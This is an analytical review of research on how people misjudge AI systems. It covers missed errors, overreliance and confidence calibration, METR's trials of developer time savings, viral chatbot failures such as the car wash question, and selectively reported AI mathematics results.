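A consultant who accepted GPT-4's wrong recommendation on the Kleding case would probably have remembered it as a time when the AI helped. As the first section noted, unnoticed errors like this inflate a user's estimate of a system, however many outputs she sees. If p is the system's true success rate and m is the share of its errors that she fails to notice, her perceived success rate is

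p + (1 − p)m.

If an AI system is right 70% of the time and a user misses half of its errors, she sees a success rate of 85%. About 18% of the answers she accepts are wrong.

A worse system can also look better than a good one. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and its errors are so clumsy that she misses only a fifth of them. She will put its success rate at 84%. If a rival is right only 70% of the time but writes so well that she misses 80% of its errors, she will put it at 94%. (These numbers are invented.)

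In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answer to each, half of which were wrong. Participants could open source links or search the web, but those who saw no extra information about the AI's uncertainty still accepted about 52% of the wrong answers.

They also rejected about 17% of the right ones, which the formula above leaves out. If r is the share of right answers that a user takes for errors, her perceived success rate is

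p(1 − r) + (1 − p)m.

If users accept 52% of wrong answers and reject 17% of right ones, a system that is right 50% of the time will appear to be right about 68% of the time. One that is right 75% of the time will appear to be right about 75% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 81% of the time. So misreading outputs can make people underrate a very good system as well as overrate a poor one. The calculation is rough because participants were choosing between two answers, and some will have agreed with the AI by guessing. People might also reject fewer right answers from a system they had come to trust.

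### Strong reactions, once people know

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a correct answer and some a wrong one. The wrong gardening answer was to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood pressure drug. After at least 30 seconds with the conversation, participants rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and the right ones 3.78.

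The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Before that, participants who had seen a right answer and those who had seen a wrong one differed in their trust in the chatbot by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Afterwards, they differed by almost two standard deviations. Among participants who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale after a wrong answer and rose by 0.5 after a right one.

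These people reacted strongly to a single failure, but only when someone pointed it out. In the experiments on algorithm aversion described earlier, participants saw the true result after every prediction. Ordinary users rarely get such feedback, so those experiments may overstate how quickly people lose confidence in an AI in practice.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 AI users, of whom 19% said they had received no false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. Some may have been lucky or asked easy questions, and others may have missed the errors. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked the answers.

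### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer rarely decline to give one when an AI offers them an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also ask the AI for advice, and in the last experiment the advice appeared automatically.

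Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, a news article on the research, that "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest in the five experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" responses fell from 17% to 1%, possibly because asking people how confident they were had encouraged them to guess. The accuracy figures combine three experiments and cover only participants who had no money at stake.

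In those three experiments, the share of questions that people answered wrongly rose from about 45% without AI to 89% with it. Around 26 points of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and the other 18 from people who would otherwise have been right.

Participants seem to have copied most of the advice. The researchers prepared 18 AI replies, three for each question. Under their scoring key, one reply was acceptable and another arguably was. Someone who copied every reply would have scored between 6% and 11%, and participants scored 9%.

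People were more careful when money was at stake. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked for advice slightly less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. But even when the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, only 8% of responses with AI were "I don't know", compared with 41% without it. Under that rule, an average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

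Under this payment rule, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%. Participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, so answering was reasonable given how confident they were. But their confidence was too high, since they were correct only 17% of the time. Participants without AI rated theirs at 38 and were correct 33% of the time.

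Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for these results on the grounds that the advice was nearly always wrong. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone whose chatbot had answered most of her earlier trivia questions correctly would be sensible to follow it on a film she had never seen. GPT-5.5 and other newer models got most of the six questions right when the researchers tried them, although all failed on the hardest. As with the Kleding case, the experiments can't show how often people get wrong advice like this. The researchers say it is also unknown whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

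### The model's confidence and the user's

A model's internal workings often contain some information about which of its answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches the user.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini for trivia. A language model assigns a probability to each word or symbol it could produce next. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". Each of the 301 participants then read the model's explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

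The researchers compared the two kinds of confidence in two ways. For calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If people give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, that group's gap is 0.30. For discrimination, they used AUC, as in the survey of 19,000 judgements, this time to measure how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is guessing).

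| Model | Measure | Model's own probabilities | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
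| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a broad trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the questions that participants saw. Someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time would overestimate its accuracy in the experiment but slightly underestimate it on the broader sample.

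People also trusted longer explanations more, but they were no better at spotting errors in them. Responses gave the answer with an explanation of about 100 words, an explanation of about 30 words, or only a statement of confidence. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. In the consulting experiment, AI similarly made wrong memos more persuasive.

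The last column of the table comes from a simulation. Participants saw explanations that began with phrases like "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the phrase matched that confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. For GPT-3.5, though, the average over all possible cut-offs was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

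Matched wording didn't make people's own answers more accurate. People could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Outside an experiment, a person who knows an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask someone, and is less likely to count it as a success.

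It is hard to get models to express certainty accurately. When asked how certain they are, models often give estimates that are less accurate than their internal signals, according to *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research that found models answering in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be partly to blame, because people prefer long, detailed explanations.

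### Do sources, warnings and extra effort help?

An aid that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, so a test of the aid has to measure both kinds of rejection. Three experiments did this.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation, source links, both or neither. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got the reasoning without the final answer. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of displaying the AI's uncertainty on their medical questions.

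| Questions | What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer only | 78% | 67% |
| Factual | Explanation | 83% | 78% |
| Factual | Sources | 68% | 73% |
| Factual | Explanation and sources | 77% | 80% |
| Logic | Ordinary advice | 56% | 66% |
| Logic | Reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Logic | Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Logic | Final answer withheld | 37% | 58% |
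| Medical | No uncertainty shown | 52% | 83% |
| Medical | One score for the whole answer | 55% | 77% |
| Medical | A score for each step of the argument | 52% | 82% |
| Medical | Uncertain words highlighted | 57% | 89% |

Percentages from different experiments aren't comparable. The factual questions were ones most people in a pilot got wrong, and the logic figures count only cases where the person first chose a different answer from the AI's.

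On the factual questions, sources were the only aid that led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. They added about 30 seconds per question when the AI was wrong and 11 when it was right. But chatbots usually explain their answers, and when an explanation was present, adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers only from 83% to 77%. People opened a source in only about a quarter of cases. Explanations helped when they contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, or about half.

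The reminder to verify was the easiest aid to provide and gave the best results on the logic questions, but it didn't clearly help on a second task, estimating how many objects were in a photograph. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time. None of the three aids made people's final answers significantly more accurate, and participants rated the advice as less helpful when they were given any of the aids.

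Everyone in that experiment answered alone before seeing the advice, but this wasn't enough for them to reliably pick the right answer afterward. They got 46% of the logic questions right after seeing the advice, and would have got 62% right if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the advice had it. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so helps.

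Withholding the AI's final answer, so that people had to work it out from its reasoning, reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 19 percentage points and of right advice by 8. The 8-point drop might be chance, but if it is real, whether withholding the answer helps depends on how accurate the AI is. Participants were right 36% of the time on their own, so when they rejected wrong advice they often gave a different wrong answer. On these figures, withholding the answer improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, it would be worthwhile only where following a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one.

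None of the uncertainty displays made people more accurate on the medical questions. When each step of the argument had a score, people even checked less. The share of questions on which they opened a link fell from 56% to 32%, perhaps because the scores made it look as if someone had already checked. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, one person did take high confidence to mean that the AI had verified its answer. Others thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, or how much of it was accurate. In Warren and colleagues' large experiment, answers labeled high-confidence were rated only 0.15 points out of 5 more accurate than those labeled low-confidence, about the same as the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers.

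Asking the chatbot again seems to help little. Before the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Across both attempts, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the advice from the consulting research to check facts outside the chat. Professional reviewers miss errors too, which is relevant to a later section about doctors who check an AI's prescriptions.

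## Time users believe AI saved them

Even a user who catches every error can misjudge how much an AI system helps her. To know whether it saved her time, she has to compare how long a task took with AI to how long it would have taken without it, which she can only estimate.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well programmers judge the time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that the programmers thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down.

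### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

The 16 developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

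The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings than the developers did, with 34 economists forecasting 39% and 54 machine learning specialists forecasting 38%.

These developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

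The developers were also free to leave the AI off whenever they thought it wouldn't help. If they had judged this well and cared only about speed, having the option to use AI could hardly have slowed them down. By that standard, they over-relied on it. Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went to writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them, even though developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

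### No task done both ways

The developers in the trial recorded their own times, so they had the evidence that contradicted their estimates of how much time AI saved them. But each developer did only about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and never did the same task both ways. Repeating a task wouldn't have helped much, because someone who already knows the solution works faster the second time.

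A rough calculation shows that a developer can learn little from such records. Suppose AI really makes tasks take 19% longer, and about two-thirds of her tasks take between half and twice as long as a typical one (a spread assumed for illustration). If she compares eight tasks with AI and seven without, there is about a 30% chance that AI will appear to have saved her time. To shrink the margin of error to the size of the effect, she would need around 120 tasks of each kind, or 240 in total, which is about as many as all 16 developers did together.

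With evidence this noisy, she should also change her mind only slightly. On the same assumptions, if she starts out 95% sure that AI will save between 4% and 40% of her time, she should end up expecting a saving of about 20%, the average the developers reported. The developers may therefore have updated reasonably from a wrong starting belief, though they did have other clues, such as the time they spent on suggestions they then rejected.

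Outside a randomized trial, a developer chooses when to use AI. If she uses it for tasks that would have gone quickly anyway, her records will make it look like AI saves time, no matter how many tasks she does.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can carry out a whole task. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

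METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

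A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, so that it saves 20% overall. If she holds back half of the 40, the trial will find a saving of only 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This assumes developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, which is plausible when a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, but less so when the difference is small.

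METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current tools. Developers who believed AI saved them 20% of their time were wrong in 2025. The same belief may now be right or too low, even if developers have become no better at judging.

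METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that the tools are improving, but it doesn't measure how much time AI saves compared with working without it.

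### Adding 27 and 56 with a chatbot

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three preregistered experiments with 2,691 participants in all. The experiments used 12 types of task, each with an easy and a harder version. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a thank-you message. Anyone could do them alone in under five minutes. The chatbot was GPT-4o.

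The second experiment compared forecasts with measurements. One sample of 600 people predicted how much time and effort tasks would take. The researchers randomly assigned a second sample of 1,001 people to do the tasks either alone or with the chatbot. They recruited the two samples separately, but 307 people were in both, so some may already have known the tasks. Participants rated effort on a seven-point scale.

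| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People knew how long they would take by themselves but thought using AI would take half as long as it did. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could have been due to chance. On the easy versions, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

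To check whether people expect too much of any helper, the researchers asked some participants to imagine getting help from a highly intelligent fellow participant. These participants expected the help to save only about 11 seconds. The high expectations were therefore specific to AI, although the researchers did not measure how much time a human helper would have saved.

In the first experiment, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks, whereas people who were only asked their preference chose it for 33%. On five of the simplest tasks, about 2% of the people asked for a preference said they would use AI, but 21% to 54% of those doing the tasks used it. Some may have been curious about the chatbot or wanted to check an answer, so not all of this use was a misjudgement about speed.

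The third experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Some of the 592 participants did two tasks with AI, some did two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Starting alone made no difference compared with the questionnaire, so the gap came from using AI earlier.

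Participants who had used AI were also less likely to agree that the tasks were faster to do alone, but on average both groups still agreed, so the third experiment is weaker evidence of a lasting illusion than the rise in use might suggest. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could be partly habit, since they measured it only minutes later. The rise does fit Biswas and colleagues' finding that impressions of AI carry over between tasks.

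### Is it really about effort?

People may prefer AI because it makes work easier, even if it isn't faster. Some of METR's developers said that using AI took less effort, and the table supports this. People saved about two-thirds of the effort they expected to save, but only about an eighth of the time. In an experiment with 1,237 people, the same group found no overall difference in completion time, but average effort fell by 0.61 points with AI (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*).

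In the experiments where people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. But people may turn to AI when they find a task hard, so the experiments that assigned people at random are better evidence. AI may also have improved the answers a little, since the researchers left wrong and careless answers out of the timings, which removed 4.7% of the answers people gave alone and 2.3% of those they gave with AI.

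Using a chatbot for a dull task isn't necessarily a mistake, even if it saves no time. But a user who says it saved her a minute is still wrong, and so is a manager who plans a schedule around that minute. Satisfaction is a poor measure of time saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

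### Other developers and better tools

METR's first trial had only 16 developers, working on code they knew extremely well, where an assistant can help least. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, warn against generalising from the slowdown they found. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that those with AI finished about 21% faster, though the margin of error was large.

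The overestimate may be more general than the slowdown, since Yu and colleagues also found an overestimate among ordinary Americans doing different tasks. But their main comparison uses people's expectations before a task. The evidence that people still overestimate the saving after weeks of real work comes mainly from METR's 16 developers.

Better models won't necessarily close the gap on simple tasks. In the companion experiment, GPT-4o took about three seconds to answer, and people spent nearly all of their time writing the prompt and dealing with the response. Even a model that was never wrong would save little of that time. Participants who were more familiar with AI didn't make smaller errors either.

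Current agents may well save a great deal of time on long programming tasks, and whether users overestimate the savings is an open question. As of May 2026, METR's own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure (METR, 2026).

### Asking staff how much time they save

In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR reported in May, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Taken literally, that is a time saving of 67%, far more than either estimate from the second trial. But the surveyed workers were different people using later tools, and they may have been answering a different question. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

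The time users report saving can differ from what they gained because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken her ten. She may report saving nine hours, but she would never have made the chart without AI. If the chart was worth only about an hour of her time, she gained almost nothing.

Some evidence suggests that the answers about value were also too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower figures than any other group, although their work may also suit AI less. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could check two of these against published work and was confident that both were exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

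Companies' logs record activity precisely but not whether it was useful. Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The median respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic calls the code figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and thinks the true gain is somewhat less than fourfold.

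In a July note, METR (2026) modelled how faster coding affects a researcher's total output. If β is the share of her time that she spent coding before AI, g is how much faster she codes with it, and σ is how easily extra code can replace her other work, her output rises by a factor of

[βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

If an employee used to spend half her time coding and now codes four times as fast, her total output rises by a factor of 1.6 when code can't replace her other work at all (an elasticity of substitution, σ, close to 0) and by a factor of 2.5 when it can do so easily (σ = 2). She could report the fourfold gain in coding accurately and still mislead anyone who took it for the gain in her total output.

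The time one person saves can also create extra work for someone else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on 300 million logged events at 718 firms. AI made coding more productive, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A survey of the people who wrote the code will miss the reviewers' extra time.

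Self-reports can also change sharply from year to year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers surveys by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. The tools improved over that year, so real savings probably did not fall that far. Different developers may have answered each survey, or developers may have got used to AI and forgotten how long the work once took.

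A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when a computer does the timing. Some doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a group of 3,442 doctors. Those who used a scribe cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient, but those without one went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period, so more than half of the apparent saving might have happened anyway. Scribes can still save time. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations and found that a scribe cut documentation time by 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes.

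METR recommends that survey designers define carefully what they are measuring, ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers themselves. Managers see the finished work, but they too have to imagine what their team would have done without AI. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that a staff survey on the use of a model provided little evidence about risk, partly because calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

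A company that plans to set staffing levels from users' estimates of the time AI saves them would do better to run a trial. It could give the tool to a random half of its teams and compare the finished work, counting the time reviewers spend on it. If staff refuse to give up AI, as many of METR's developers did, the company could give half of the teams a new model a month before the others. This would show how much time the upgrade saves, but not how much AI saves overall.

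## Widely shared failures, widely shared successes and outdated trials

People also judge AI from outputs that someone else chose to show them. A screenshot of an absurd mistake or news of a solved mathematical problem can reach millions of people, who are usually not told how many attempts it was chosen from.

### The car wash question

For a long time, chatbots' best-known absurd mistake was miscounting the r's in "strawberry". They often answered two instead of three. A question that Anuradha Weeraman posted early in 2026 took its place. It asked whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. Many chatbots recommended walking, even though the car needs to be there.

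Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to the models through Opper, a company that sells access to them. On the first try, 11 answered "drive" and 42 answered "walk". He then asked each model ten more times:

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
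| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, every Llama and Mistral model |

Over the 530 repeat runs, the models were right 20% of the time, almost the same as the 21% on the first try. A single run of each model therefore estimated the average well but was misleading about some models. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and wrong in all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and right in six of its ten repeats. Sonar's one success was also less impressive than it looked, because its reason for driving was that walking burns calories and food takes energy to produce.

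Wunderlich goes too far in concluding that the right answer isn't accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. By the calculation in the first section, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. He also used each provider's default settings, and one user who turned on reasoning got the right answer from two Claude models that had scored zero.

Of 10,000 people who saw the same question, 71.5% correctly chose "drive". Respondents answered in short surveys inside mobile apps and gained nothing by being right, so some of those who got it wrong probably didn't read the question carefully.

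Later results are mixed. Opper later built a tool that polls many models at once. In its poll *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were still for walking. In another Opper poll, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive". But a right answer to a famous question is weak evidence of improvement, because discussions of the question may have entered the model's training data. A new question with the same catch would be a better test.

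### One failure in 10,000

If a chatbot makes an absurd mistake once in every 10,000 conversations, a million conversations will include about 100 such mistakes. Even if each person who sees one has only a 1% chance of posting a screenshot, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will.

A much worse chatbot that made the mistake once in every ten conversations would produce screenshots too, so a screenshot hardly helps anyone tell which of the two chatbots they are dealing with. The mistake is much stronger evidence when it appears in a user's own first conversation, where it is 1,000 times as likely with the worse chatbot. Her conversation is a more or less random sample, while the screenshot was selected from a very large number of conversations.

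The car wash failure was different because anyone could reproduce it. But the question itself was selected, because people try many trick questions on chatbots and share the ones that work. A model's failure rate on a shared question is therefore weak evidence of its failure rate on the others. The questions that spread also tend to be very easy for people, and people already give extra weight to failures on easy questions.

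### When a simple failure shows a real weakness

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a simple failure can still reveal a real weakness. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks makes a similar case. A model may write a coherent scene for a novel but lose track of what a question is about when familiar associations point to a different answer, a weakness that impressive demonstrations don't test for.

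The car wash results give this argument some support. Most of the models failed every time, and their wrong answers all gave the same reason, that 50 metres is a short distance. The failure also occurred with another wording. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes chatbots that frequently recommended walking when the distance was 100 feet. By contrast, when the models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed a simple task, they usually passed near-identical versions of it.

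How far a failure generalises depends on its cause. Language models process text in chunks that are usually longer than one letter, which explains much of their trouble counting the letters in "strawberry". This is a reason to expect mistakes in other letter puzzles, but not in a summary of a contract. If models fail the car wash question because an obvious cue outweighs the question's purpose, similar failures should appear in other tasks with misleading cues, such as a customer's request for the quickest delivery to an address she is about to leave.

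chorrocks also says that finding one kind of failure tells us nothing about other kinds. That is a good reason not to infer common sense from a well-written scene. It is an equally good reason not to infer from the car wash question that a model can't program.

### Ten solved problems out of how many?

AI's results in mathematics are an example of widely shared successes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

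Others tried to guess the success rate. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a rumour from a mathematician's blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the rate 2%. A comment on Understanding AI put it at 1% to 5% at most. If the rumour was right and failures cost as much as successes, each result actually cost up to $100,000, 50 times the advertised price.

The proofs are just as valuable if the success rate is low. A mathematician can check each proof and throw away the failed attempts, which cost her only money. But people need to know the success rate if they want to give the system a problem of their own or use AI for work where mistakes are hard to spot.

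Many of the earlier successes were on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An online list has 1,179 of them. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes them as ranging from minor curiosities to central open problems. Early in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao put the success rate of AI tools on these problems at one or two percent. When researchers ran one AI agent on 700 that were listed as open, it resolved four, or 0.6%.

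Even the number of solved Erdős problems can mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that "open" on the list of problems sometimes meant only that nobody had found the existing solution. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved", but the article notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years before.

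When OpenAI announced a large set of new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), it did publish statistics on the problems the model had attempted, including how many there were. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% (about 6% of all the problems it tried) and solved special cases of another 27%.

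Leech and colleagues call this insanely impressive but point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Readers could therefore have seen rates of 2%, 45% and 9% for OpenAI's internal models within about two months. A harder or less selected set of problems could explain the fall from 45% to 9%, but better models can't, so a success rate is of little use without a description of the problems.

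Knowing the total number of results can also correct a false impression of what AI is good at. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Someone who generalised from the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, one of the most famous results of 2026, might think that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

### Lists that AI companies didn't choose

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself. Results on a list that someone else set in advance are better evidence, because nobody can drop the failures afterwards.

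In February 2026 a group of mathematicians started First Proof, which set ten problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but not published the proofs, and they gave AI systems a week to solve them. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that their team got solutions to two. According to Nature, nobody could independently check that the AI systems in the first round had worked without human help, so for the second round the organisers ran the models themselves and had 30 mathematicians check the answers.

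Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems in that round got a passing grade. Four AI systems took part, and a problem counted as solved if any of them solved it, so a single system may have done worse. Ten problems is also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from research problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 35% to 93%.

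Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* offers a larger fixed set as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions. When the comment on Understanding AI was written, AI systems had solved 3 of the set's 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. A computer program can check any proposed solution, which makes grading easy but excludes problems that can't be checked this way. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests counting solutions to well-known lists that predate AI, such as David Hilbert's, and calls this a crude measure.

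The broadest attempt, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, which agrees with the OpenAI figures.

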